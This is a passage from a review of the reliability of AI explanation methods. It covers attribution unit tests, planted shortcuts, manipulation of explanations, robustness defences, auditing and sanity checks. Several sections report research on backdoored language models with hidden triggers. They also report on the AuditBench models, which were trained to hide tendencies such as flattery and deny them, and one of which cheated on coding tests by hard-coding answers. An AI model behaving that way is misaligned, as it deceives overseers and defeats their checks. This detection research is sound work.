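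The test favours SHAP, because exact marginal SHAP values would always get a perfect score. Since SHAP is linear and complete, $\phi_2 + \phi_3$ must equal the contribution of $x_2x_3$ minus its average, and the test adds the average back. SHAP's errors therefore come from approximations such as sampling, and they do not show how well it divides credit between $x_2$ and $x_3$. When features are correlated, even exact conditional SHAP values would miss the test's answers. The paper nevertheless calls it surprising that SHAPR, a version of SHAP that takes the conditional approach, did much worse.

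Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where each test checks one small piece of behaviour. They set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network does one known thing. All the methods passed or nearly passed the simplest test, a weighted sum. These are the mean squared errors on harder ones:

| Method | One feature cancels another | One feature changes another's weight | A value of zero that matters | AND rule | OR rule |
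|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0 | 11.9 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a feature an attribution of 0 whenever its value is 0, even if that value is important, such as a patient's heart rate of 0.

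Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values, so with the same baseline they should agree. Kernel SHAP's errors on the AND and OR rules are much larger, probably because the software was set to draw too few samples, so this table is not good evidence that SHAP cannot handle logical rules.

The cancellation test shows that even a "correct" answer involves a choice. Suppose a normal temperature lowers a patient's risk score by 2, unless the patient has taken a fever-reducing drug, which cancels the effect. For a patient with both, gradient methods may return 0 for each feature, because the hand-built network's gradient is zero there. The Shapley values are −1 for the temperature and +1 for the drug, which are each feature's average effect over the two orders in which the features can be added. Lee and colleagues seem to count −2 and +2 as correct. The squared error would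 then be 4 for the gradient methods' zeros and 1 for the Shapley values, which roughly fits the reported 0.175 and 0.055. If so, the error reported for Shapley value sampling arises mainly because Shapley values, by definition, differ from the values counted as correct.

Tests on hand-built networks can also overstate an explanation method's weakness. On ordinary trained networks with the same cancelling features, Integrated Gradients had an error of only 0.060. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish.

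One test exposed a programming fault in Captum, a widely used software library. The test uses features that add the same amount to every class's score and so cannot affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT, an explanation method that compares a network's internal signals with those for a baseline, should assign these features no importance, but Captum's version had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step applied in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error to 0.

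An explanation method that does well on one kind of test may not do well on another. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) planted tell-tale words in text classifiers and found that method settings that earlier work had dismissed as inferior could be better at uncovering them.

### Newer vision and language models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm the older findings that explanations reveal an obvious fault to someone who knows what to look for, but are much less reliable when the fault is weaker.

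Lee and colleagues trained image classifiers on shapes in front of textured backgrounds. In a convolutional network, 94% to 96% of the attribution fell on the shape when the background gave no clue to the class, and about half did when it gave one. In a vision transformer, the share fell from 68%–71% without the clue to 49%–58% with it. The heat maps of both models thus changed when the background offered a shortcut. But even without the shortcut, so much of the transformer's attribution fell on the background that a user could easily think the model was faulty.

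They also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. In a version that did so very reliably, removing one word at a time put all of the attribution on the trigger. Shapley value sampling put 67% there, LIME 37%, Kernel SHAP 14% and Integrated Gradients 4%. In a version that was less reliable but better at other tasks, no method put more than 8% on the trigger. An attacker would presumably prefer this version, since a model that does badly at other tasks would attract attention.

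Attribution to a model's internal features has a similar weakness. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models with a planted trigger that makes them answer in French. In the late layers, a feature can get a high attribution because it helps produce French text, even though changing it does not control the trigger. The paper therefore treats attribution as supporting evidence and tests features by switching them off or strengthening them.

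Tracing a planted behaviour to the training examples that caused it can work well if the user measures their effect on the right quantity. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) planted a behaviour that appeared on 81% of the prompts meant to trigger it. Ranking the training examples by their effect on the answer's score identified the responsible ones with an average precision of 0.87, compared with 0.48 when ranking by effect on the response's loss. Removing the top 10% of examples in the better ranking reduced the behaviour's rate to about 5%.

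Combining explanations from many inputs also helps to find shortcuts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that a shortcut may appear in a different place in each picture, so it is easy to miss in single heat maps. Its tables of average attribution per image region revealed shortcuts that barely affected accuracy. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extracted the seconds of sound that explained each decision, used language models to describe them, and looked for recurring themes. They found that one classifier recognised applause by the laughter around it. The engineer with the knee X-rays needs a method like this, which does not require the user to guess the shortcut beforehand.

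Planted faults in language models can be more complicated than a trigger word. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden tendencies, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to deny them. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the tendency in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that inspect a model's internals helped somewhat on the easiest group of models, but on average they made the agent slightly worse on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

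The agent had the same trouble as the human participants, although these tools are not feature attributions. One target model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. A tool highlighted an internal feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic coding questions instead of looking for the cheating.

### Planted faults and natural ones

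When researchers plant a fault, they know what a correct explanation should show, which they don't know for natural faults. For example, the word "never" is strongly associated with contradictions in a standard dataset of sentence pairs, but this doesn't prove that a model trained on the data uses the word. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether models use such cues by rewriting sentences to remove them without changing the relationship between the sentences. The language model BERT relied on nine of ten suspicious cues, and another model, RoBERTa, relied on six. An explanation of RoBERTa that highlighted all ten would have been wrong about four.

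Planted faults are probably easier to find than many natural ones, because a tag or a trigger word sits in one place and people can see it. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), medical image classifiers also exploit subtle cues that people do not notice, including traces of a patient's sex, age or race. The blurred background is the planted signal most like these cues, and every heat-map method failed on it. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training on one behaviour may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops by itself.

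However, explanations have revealed some natural shortcuts that are visible. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) had a model separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the top concepts was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which show that a doctor already considered the patient ill.

Chest X-rays also provide a large test on natural errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on images from one American hospital and tested them there, at another American hospital and at two in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false, depending on the network and the site. The researchers measured how strongly the heat map for each reported finding concentrated on the chest, and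 tested whether this helped separate true findings from false ones.

Adding the heat maps to the model's own confidence never improved the detection of errors by more than about 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one network, findings whose heat maps concentrated more on the chest were slightly more often wrong at the original hospital but more often right in Hanoi. A detector tuned at the original hospital therefore did worse in Hanoi with the heat maps than without them. In the Hanoi images, 57% of this network's reported findings were false. Keeping the half with the highest confidence lowered that to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heat maps lowered it only to 50%.

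A radiologist might get more information from a heat map than this single number contains, since the number does not depend on whether the map highlights a tumour or a healthy part of the same lung. But the maps often highlighted the wrong place. On images that radiologists had marked, the brightest point of the better network's Grad-CAM map fell inside the abnormal area 58% of the time, compared with 89% for the radiologists.

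## Deliberate manipulation of explanations

In the experiments with planted faults, explanations often failed to reveal faults that nobody was trying to hide, but some providers have a reason to hide them. A lender would rather give a rejected applicant a reason that the applicant cannot contest in court, and a company that screens job applications wants its decisions to look fair. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) sort manipulations by whether the manipulator can change the input, the model or the whole system.

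### What researchers have demonstrated

An attacker with access to the input can manipulate an explanation by altering a single image or record. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues showed that changes too small to see can transform a heat map without changing the predicted class. A model's owner can also influence explanations through the model itself. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race or sex while LIME and SHAP attributed their predictions to harmless features.

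A provider with access to the whole system controls every step from data preparation to the chart that shows the explanation. Several studies showed that such a provider can present an unfair model's decisions with explanations from a fairer one. The provider can also shrink an attribution by choosing different age or race groups, without changing the model.

These demonstrations prove that someone with the stated access can manipulate explanations, but not how often this happens. An outsider usually controls only the input, while a lender controls all three points, so which demonstrations are relevant depends on whom the reader of an explanation distrusts.

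### Why manipulation is possible

One reason is that a model's slope can vary far more than its output, as in the earlier sine example. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit on this for a one-layer model $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$. If $\phi$ is the gradient, then

$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \le \max|H''| \cdot \|w\|^2 \cdot \|x' - x\|$$

$H''$ is the curvature of $H$. Ordinary training optimizes for correct outputs and does little to keep the curvature low, so the right-hand side can be large even when two inputs look identical. The problem is worse for photographs because tiny changes add up across many numbers. A colour image 224 pixels square consists of about 150,000 numbers. Changing each by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 is hard to see but moves the image a distance of almost 4.

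The other reason applies to explainers such as LIME and SHAP, which query the model on artificial inputs. Many of these inputs are unlike the real cases used to test accuracy. A model can therefore behave in any way on them without losing accuracy, even though that behaviour shapes its explanations. Models that react to black patches have the same weakness by accident.

A provider who controls the whole system needs neither of these weaknesses. It can produce a perfectly faithful explanation of the wrong model.

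### What must stay fixed when what changes

Noppel and Wressnegger express each notion of robustness as a condition on pairs of inputs. If two inputs are close together, or have the same predicted class, or both, their explanations must be similar. "Similar" can mean identical, at most $\varepsilon$ apart, or at most $K$ times as far apart as the inputs. The last version implies the second for nearby inputs, because inputs within $\delta$ of each other must have explanations within $K\delta$. Researchers have used the name "attributional robustness" for more than one of these conditions, so two methods with that label may offer different protection.

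The right condition depends on what the attacker wants:

| Attacker's aim | Condition that would prevent it |
|---|---|
| Change the explanation, keep the predicted class | Nearby inputs with the same class have similar explanations |
| Change both | Nearby inputs have similar explanations, whatever their class |
| Change the predicted class, keep the explanation | Nearby inputs with different classes have clearly different explanations |

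The last two conditions contradict each other. Suppose a lender approves scores of 0.75 or more, and two almost identical applicants score 0.749 and 0.751. One condition requires similar explanations for them, and the other requires different ones. Meeting the condition that requires similar explanations also helps the third attacker, who might want to change the diagnosis on an X-ray while keeping the heat map as unsuspicious as before.

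Similar explanations seem right for the applicants because their scores are nearly equal. A hospital that uses heat maps to spot tampered images has more reason to want the explanation to change when the diagnosis does, so no single robustness score can serve both cases.

### Smoother models

If high curvature makes attributions easy to manipulate, training a smoother model should help. Bhusal and colleagues tested adversarial training, which involves repeatedly altering each image slightly to make the model perform as badly as possible, then training on the altered image. They also tested adding a layer that blurs the network's internal maps. In the table, instability means the change in the gradient explanation relative to the change in the model's output, so lower is better.

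| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary / adversarial / with blur | Instability: ordinary / adversarial / with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 89.9% / 79.9% / 80.3% | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% / 80.5% / 80.8% | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% / 70.8% / 66.6% | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the heat maps sparser and more stable when the researchers added random noise to the images, but it lowered accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points. It also increased instability relative to the output, which is the change in the explanation divided by the change in the model's output. Part of that increase may occur because adversarial training makes the outputs change less, which raises the ratio even if the explanations are no more erratic than before. Blurring reduced this instability, though never to the level seen with ordinary training and hardly at all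 on CIFAR-10.

Random noise is a much weaker test than a deliberate attack on the heat map. Participants in a 65-person study rated the maps from the blurred networks as more trustworthy, but a manipulated map can look trustworthy too.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) propose a larger learning rate as an alternative to penalising curvature directly during training, which they report takes about four times as much computation. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. Large steps tend to overshoot narrow minima of the error, so training settles where the error changes gently with the weights. They prove, under idealised assumptions about the last phase of training, that the error then also curves less as the input changes. In tests on ImageNette, the larger learning rate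 made gradient explanations harder to attack and kept accuracy competitive, although the explicit penalty gave the highest accuracy.

The benefit often does not extend to explanations that use a transformer's attention weights, which show how much the network draws on each part of the input. These weights must add up to 1. For an input with two parts, an attack that shifts the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1) moves them a distance of 1.41. If the network can only produce weights between 0.4 and 0.6, no attack can move them more than 0.28. A larger learning rate allows more concentrated weights, so an attack can move them further. Mehrpanah and colleagues restored the benefit by removing the rule that the weights add up to 1, but they did this to confirm the cause, not as a finished solution.

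Whoever trains the model has to apply these defences, so they can protect an honest hospital from an outsider who tampers with images, but they don't help a loan applicant who distrusts the lender.

### Guarantees for individual pixels

Training a smoother model makes attacks harder without ruling them out. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee instead. They make 100 noisy copies of an image, compute a heat map for each, and record whether each pixel ranks among the most important. If a pixel gets the same result in more than a share $\tau$ of all possible noisy copies, which they check with a statistical test on the 100, its status cannot change under any alteration of the image shorter than

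$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $\tau$ of the area to its left. With the usual settings, $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is 0.10. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence and applies to the combined result of the noisy copies, not to the original heat map.

Twelve explanation methods were tested on five image classifiers. With the gradient, Integrated Gradients and similar methods, almost no input pixels qualified. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which averages the model's output over many random masks, did best.

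A radius of 0.10 is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that length spread evenly over the image alters each value by less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. Repetto and colleagues' attack on medical images allowed each pixel to change by up to two levels, which can add up to a distance about 30 times as long on an image of this size. A larger radius requires more noise or a stricter threshold, and either one reduces the number of pixels that qualify.

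A guaranteed pixel can also be uninformative. At the last layer of one network, gradient maps had very high rates of guaranteed pixels because they formed nearly the same grid pattern every time. When the researchers put four pictures side by side, these maps were no better than chance at locating the one that matched the class. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier guarantees rely on heavily smoothed classifiers and are often too conservative. It proposes a probabilistic guarantee and reports that mild smoothing balances accuracy and stability better.

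### Checks on the data, the model and the output

Noppel and Wressnegger knew of no method for cleaning training data specifically to prevent attacks on explanations, and no thorough study of how to detect models altered to give misleading explanations. Defences against ordinary attacks may help. For example, a buyer can retrain a purchased model on trusted data and remove some of its neurons, which tends to erase hidden triggers. This takes computation and a clean dataset, and it is unclear whether it works on a model that predicts normally but gives misleading explanations.

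Some tools for finding suspicious inputs or training examples rely on explanations, so an attack on the explanations could also disable the tools. Another defense is to combine several explanation methods, since an attack on one often fails against the others. This multiplies the computation required, and an attacker who expects the combination can target all of the methods.

An auditor can also test whether an explanation fits the model's decisions on real cases. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called AXE. For each person, AXE finds the most similar people in the data, comparing them only on the features that the explanation ranks highest, and predicts the model's decision about that person from its decisions about the similar people. If a model decides by race, the prediction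 will nearly always be right when the explanation ranks race highest, but less reliable when it ranks an irrelevant feature highest, because the similar people will have received a mixture of decisions.

A test of AXE used ten models of the kind Slack and colleagues built, with data on credit and crime. The correct explanation scored between 0.955 and 1 and the misleading ones at most 0.765, so AXE ranked the correct explanation highest for every model. Two older checks alter features and measure how the model's output changes. One failed on three of the ten models and the other on seven. Both query the model with artificial inputs, so the manipulation that misleads LIME and SHAP can mislead them too.

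These cases were easy in one respect, because each model based its real decisions on a single feature. AXE also measures only which features predict the decision, so if a person's neighbourhood almost determines their race in the data, an explanation that names neighbourhood will score nearly as well as one that names race.

### Auditing explanations after the fact

Rejected applicants might pool their decisions and explanations to look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how much data this takes. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within some region around the applicant, so an auditor can test the rule on other people in that region. If the smallest region contains a share $\lambda$ of the population, the data needed grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. With 10,000 applicants, a region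 covering one person in a thousand contains about ten applicants, but a region covering one in a million probably contains none.

The region an explanation applies to can become tiny when there are many features. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model assigns the middle sphere to a different class from the other two. At a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or cover at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

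Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations. This is too strong, because they also accept that anchors can be auditable on tables with few features. Their lower bound describes the worst case, and their framework does not cover SHAP, whose explanations have no obvious region where they apply. Even a successful audit would show only that the explanations match the model locally, and they could still mislead.

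They recommend an independent auditor with more access, such as to the full model and its parameters, or even the training data. Even being able to query the model would help, because the auditor could create cases inside a region instead of waiting for them to occur. The auditor could also test a sensitive feature directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, preferably starting from real applicants.

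Access to the provider's code is not enough to detect manipulation if many valid explanations exist. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman whose lender tells her that she would have got the loan with 10,000 euros more income and two more years of work. The lender does not tell her that she would also have got it if she were male.

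In one simulation, a provider avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status, and an auditor reran the stated procedure. When the provider claimed to choose the counterfactual closest to the original person, the auditor detected the selection. When the provider claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found no sign of selection in the first ten cases and found signs in only eight of the first 100. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten random cases would miss the selection 43% of the time, and would need to check 36 for a 95% chance of catching it.

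Detection was even harder without the random seeds. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, one with the sensitive features off limits and one without restrictions. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so an auditor could not have identified it by looking for worse results. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust standard, reproducible procedures more than later detection. If the provider has to fix the model, seeds, selection criterion and tie-breaking rule before seeing any explanations, it has far less freedom to choose among them.

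Cryptography can enforce part of such a commitment without revealing the model. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a bank publishes a code that ties it to one set of model weights. It then sends each customer a prediction, a LIME explanation and a proof that it ran LIME correctly on that model. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number to LIME's sampling, which prevents the bank from rerunning LIME with different samples and choosing the explanation it prefers.

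For standard LIME on small neural networks, creating a proof took up to 1.5 minutes and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, and LIME used 300 altered copies instead of several thousand. Rounding the weights to suit the cryptography reduced accuracy by about 1%.

The proof prevents the bank from explaining a different model than the one it used, but Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot reveal whether the model was trained so that its explanations look harmless. They point to cryptographic proofs of how the bank trained the model as a way to address this. An auditor with enough real cases and the model's decisions on them could also use a check like AXE.

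## Tests of explanation reliability and how far to trust them

Researchers know what a correct explanation should show when they plant a fault in a model or set a network's weights by hand. Nobody knows this for an ordinary trained model, and explanation methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. To choose between methods, researchers test for properties that any good explanation should have. For instance, scrambling the model should change the explanation, and removing the top-ranked features should change the prediction. Other researchers have found that good explanations can fail these tests and useless ones can pass.

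### Scrambling what the model has learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the heat maps of some popular explanation methods look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that traces outlines without using any model. An engineer may find such a picture convincing but can't use it to find out what a particular network has learned. The researchers proposed two randomization tests to catch methods with this problem.

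One test destroys the network's weights in stages:

1. Compute the heat map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until no learned weights are left. (This is cascading randomization. For Inception v3, a classifier of ordinary photographs, it took 17 steps.)
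4. Compare each new map with the original.

In the other test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can do this only by memorising, and it guesses on new images. The researchers then compared the new network's heat maps with those of a properly trained network. If a method highlights the same parts of an image for both networks, its maps can't be explaining how images relate to labels.

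They compared maps by structural similarity, edge directions, and the rank correlation of pixels, which they computed both with signed attributions and with absolute values.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed a lot when the weights were randomized, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as they travel back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed in the same way.

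The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomized several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

A four-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose the pixels have brightness 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and every gradient is either +1 or −1. The absolute values of gradient times input are then also 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, whatever the signs of the gradients. A map that ignores signs is therefore a copy of the image and looks exactly the same before and after randomization. If the new signs are random, the rank correlation between the signed maps is zero on average.

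Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why an untrained network can produce outlines. Their example is a network that slides a filter of nine weights $w_{kl}$ across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an even patch of sky, the filter gives the same result everywhere, so all the pixels have the same gradient. Near an edge, some of the nine positions are on and others are off, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up in the map. This happens with random weights too.

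### How much the verdict depends on the task

Some of the original failures came from details of the comparison. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes if the test keeps the signs of the attributions. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues traced the problem to the method's last step, which multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. Without this step, the structural similarity between the original and randomized maps fell by about half.

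They also ran the test on BERT after training it to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive. Here even the full version of Integrated Gradients passed, with a median similarity near zero after randomization. BERT represents each word by several hundred numbers, and the explainer adds up their attributions to get one score per word. Positive and negative attributions cancel in the sum, so little of the input's pattern is left. A method may therefore pass on text even if it fails on photographs.

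Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the maps for a trained and an untrained network can be similar and both be right. In a standard dataset of handwritten digits, each image shows only a digit on a blank background, so an untrained network reacts to the strokes and a trained network has to use them too. A faithful explainer could highlight the digit for both.

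In their terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researchers use to compare maps. They propose adding up the differences over several tasks $t$ on which the same image $x$ could appear:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[\phi(x; M_t) - \phi(x; M')\big]\,\Pr(t \mid x)$$

An explanation method is insensitive to the model only if, for every task, it gives the same explanations for a model trained on that task as for an untrained model.

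They then designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on unusual parts of the image. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture contained a digit and possibly a rectangle or a circle, and one network was trained to classify the digit while another was trained to classify the shape. In a third, each image put two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided Backpropagation passed all three tests. Its maps for the trained networks highlighted the relevant object, while its map for an untrained network highlighted both the espresso and the baboon.

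The evidence is example maps judged by eye, the practice the 2018 paper warned against. But it is much easier to see which of two objects a map highlights than to compare textures. These examples refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model altogether. The method is still not useful to an engineer whose images each contain a single centred object, because its maps of those images look the same whether or not the model has been trained. The engineer learns nothing from them about what training changed, whether they look the same because both are right or because the method is insensitive.

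The test with shuffled labels has a similar weakness. A network that memorises a wrong label for a particular image of a 3 still has to tell it from other digits by its strokes, so a faithful map could highlight the strokes whether the network was trained on true or shuffled labels.

### Why noise passes and good maps can fail

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began by showing that two tests gave conflicting results. In the first, they randomized the weights of three image classifiers, and Guided Backpropagation did badly. In the second, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better on this second test, run on 1,000 photographs, than the gradient, gradient times input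 and Integrated Gradients.

They give two reasons why the randomization test might be misleading. The first is that noise gets excellent scores. Structural similarity contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and $C$ is negligible, the factor is just the correlation between the maps. Two maps of random dots have a correlation of about zero, which counts as the greatest possible sensitivity to the model. The gradients of deep networks often resemble noise, so the gradient's good result may owe as much to its noise as to its faithfulness.

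A control could help distinguish changes caused by randomizing the weights from changes caused by the explainer's own instability. If an explainer uses random sampling, researchers can rerun it on the unchanged network, as in the experiments that measured a noise floor for grouped ages. The plain gradient gives the same map every time, so its control would have to use a barely altered image. If a method's maps change as much in the control as after randomization, the test has not shown that the method responds to the weights.

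The second reason is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake in a photo, the layers above can't respond to it either, whatever their weights. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank before and after randomization, which makes the two maps similar. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should also have changed little.

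Strong signals also tend to remain influential after randomization. Suppose one group of channels is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights connect both to a neuron in the next layer. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's is larger only about 3% of the time. So the regions that strongly activate the lower layers will usually dominate the map even if the layers above are random.

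This argument favors LRP, which several of the paper's authors, including Binder, helped invent. But the argument about blank regions is hard to dispute, because it assumes only that explanations should give no credit to features the model ignores. Binder and colleagues still recommend the test, but only for checking whether randomization has any effect on an explanation, not for ranking the methods that pass.

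*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two revised versions of the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT measures how much more complex the explanation becomes once all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents the same two versions. Efficient MPRT should reject random dots, which are equally complex before and after randomization. But it assumes that a trained network's explanation is simpler than an untrained one's, which may not hold for a network that uses small cues from all over the image.

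The network's design can also decide the result. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested three networks that find and name objects in photographs. They judged the randomized maps on six visual criteria, such as whether a map still traced edges, with a top score of 7:

| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
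|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLU units. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods coincide on this network and Guided Backpropagation's usual failure disappears. With Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern that kept the structural similarity high even when the grid moved. The paper is inconsistent about whether this counts as a failure. According to the captions, Faster R-CNN fails, but according to the text, every method passes. The scores are only a rough guide because the test used 15 images and its criteria depend on the viewer's judgement. Still, they show that a method's results on one network are poor evidence of how it will perform on another.

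### Removing the highlighted features

A removal test alters the input and leaves the trained model unchanged. In the deletion test, the researcher replaces the features with fill-in values one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve of these outputs is better. The insertion test starts with an input made entirely of fill-in values and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a larger area is better because the output should rise quickly.

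Take the linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ at the input $(1, 3, 2)$, where the output is 11. With zeros as the baseline, SHAP's attributions are 3, 6 and 2, so it ranks feature 2 first. Suppose the average input is $(0, 3, 1)$. With that as the baseline, the attributions are 3, 0 and 1, and feature 2 comes last. The gradient is 3, 2 and 1. The table gives the output after each deletion, followed by the total:

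| Ranking | Fill-in: zeros | Fill-in: averages |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP with zero baseline (2, 1, 3) | 5, 2, 0: total 7 | 11, 8, 7: total 26 |
| Gradient (1, 2, 3) | 8, 2, 0: total 10 | 8, 8, 7: total 23 |
| SHAP with average baseline (1, 3, 2) | 8, 6, 0: total 14 | 8, 7, 7: total 22 |

Lower totals are better, so changing the fill-in value exactly reverses the order of the three methods. All the rankings are correct, but each version of SHAP scores best when the test's fill-in value matches the baseline used for the explanation. A researcher who compares methods with a single fill-in value is therefore partly measuring which method uses that value as its baseline.

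Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove this for linear models in general. Let $u_1$ be the feature deleted first, $u_2$ the second and so on. With zeros as the fill-in, the deletion total for $d$ features is

$$d\,f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}x_{u_i}$$

when the model has no constant term. The first feature's contribution is missing at all $d$ steps, the second's at $d-1$ steps, and so on. The total is therefore smallest when the features with the largest $w_i x_i$ go first, which is the order that gradient times input gives.

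They also consider a fill-in that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the feature. Their formula implies that the best order is then the reverse of the gradient's, although they conclude that it is the gradient's own order. Adding a positive number to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the smallest weights should go first. In the example, the gradient's order gives an expected total of 40 and the reverse gives 38. The error does not affect the main conclusion, because the best order still depends on the weights with one fill-in and on the contributions with the other.

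To see how much this matters, Picard and colleagues applied the deletion test to more than 15 attribution methods, using ResNet50 and over 2,000 photographs. The fill-ins for deleted pixels included zeros, average values, random noise, shuffled pixels and versions of the image that kept only some of its spatial frequencies. The methods' ranking changed substantially with the fill-in. Rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer.

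### Insertion and off-distribution images

The insertion rankings for ResNet50 were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues found an explanation that weakens the case for insertion as the better test. They measured how unusual each partly filled image was for the network by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far off-distribution, while the deletion score came mostly from images that were still fairly normal.

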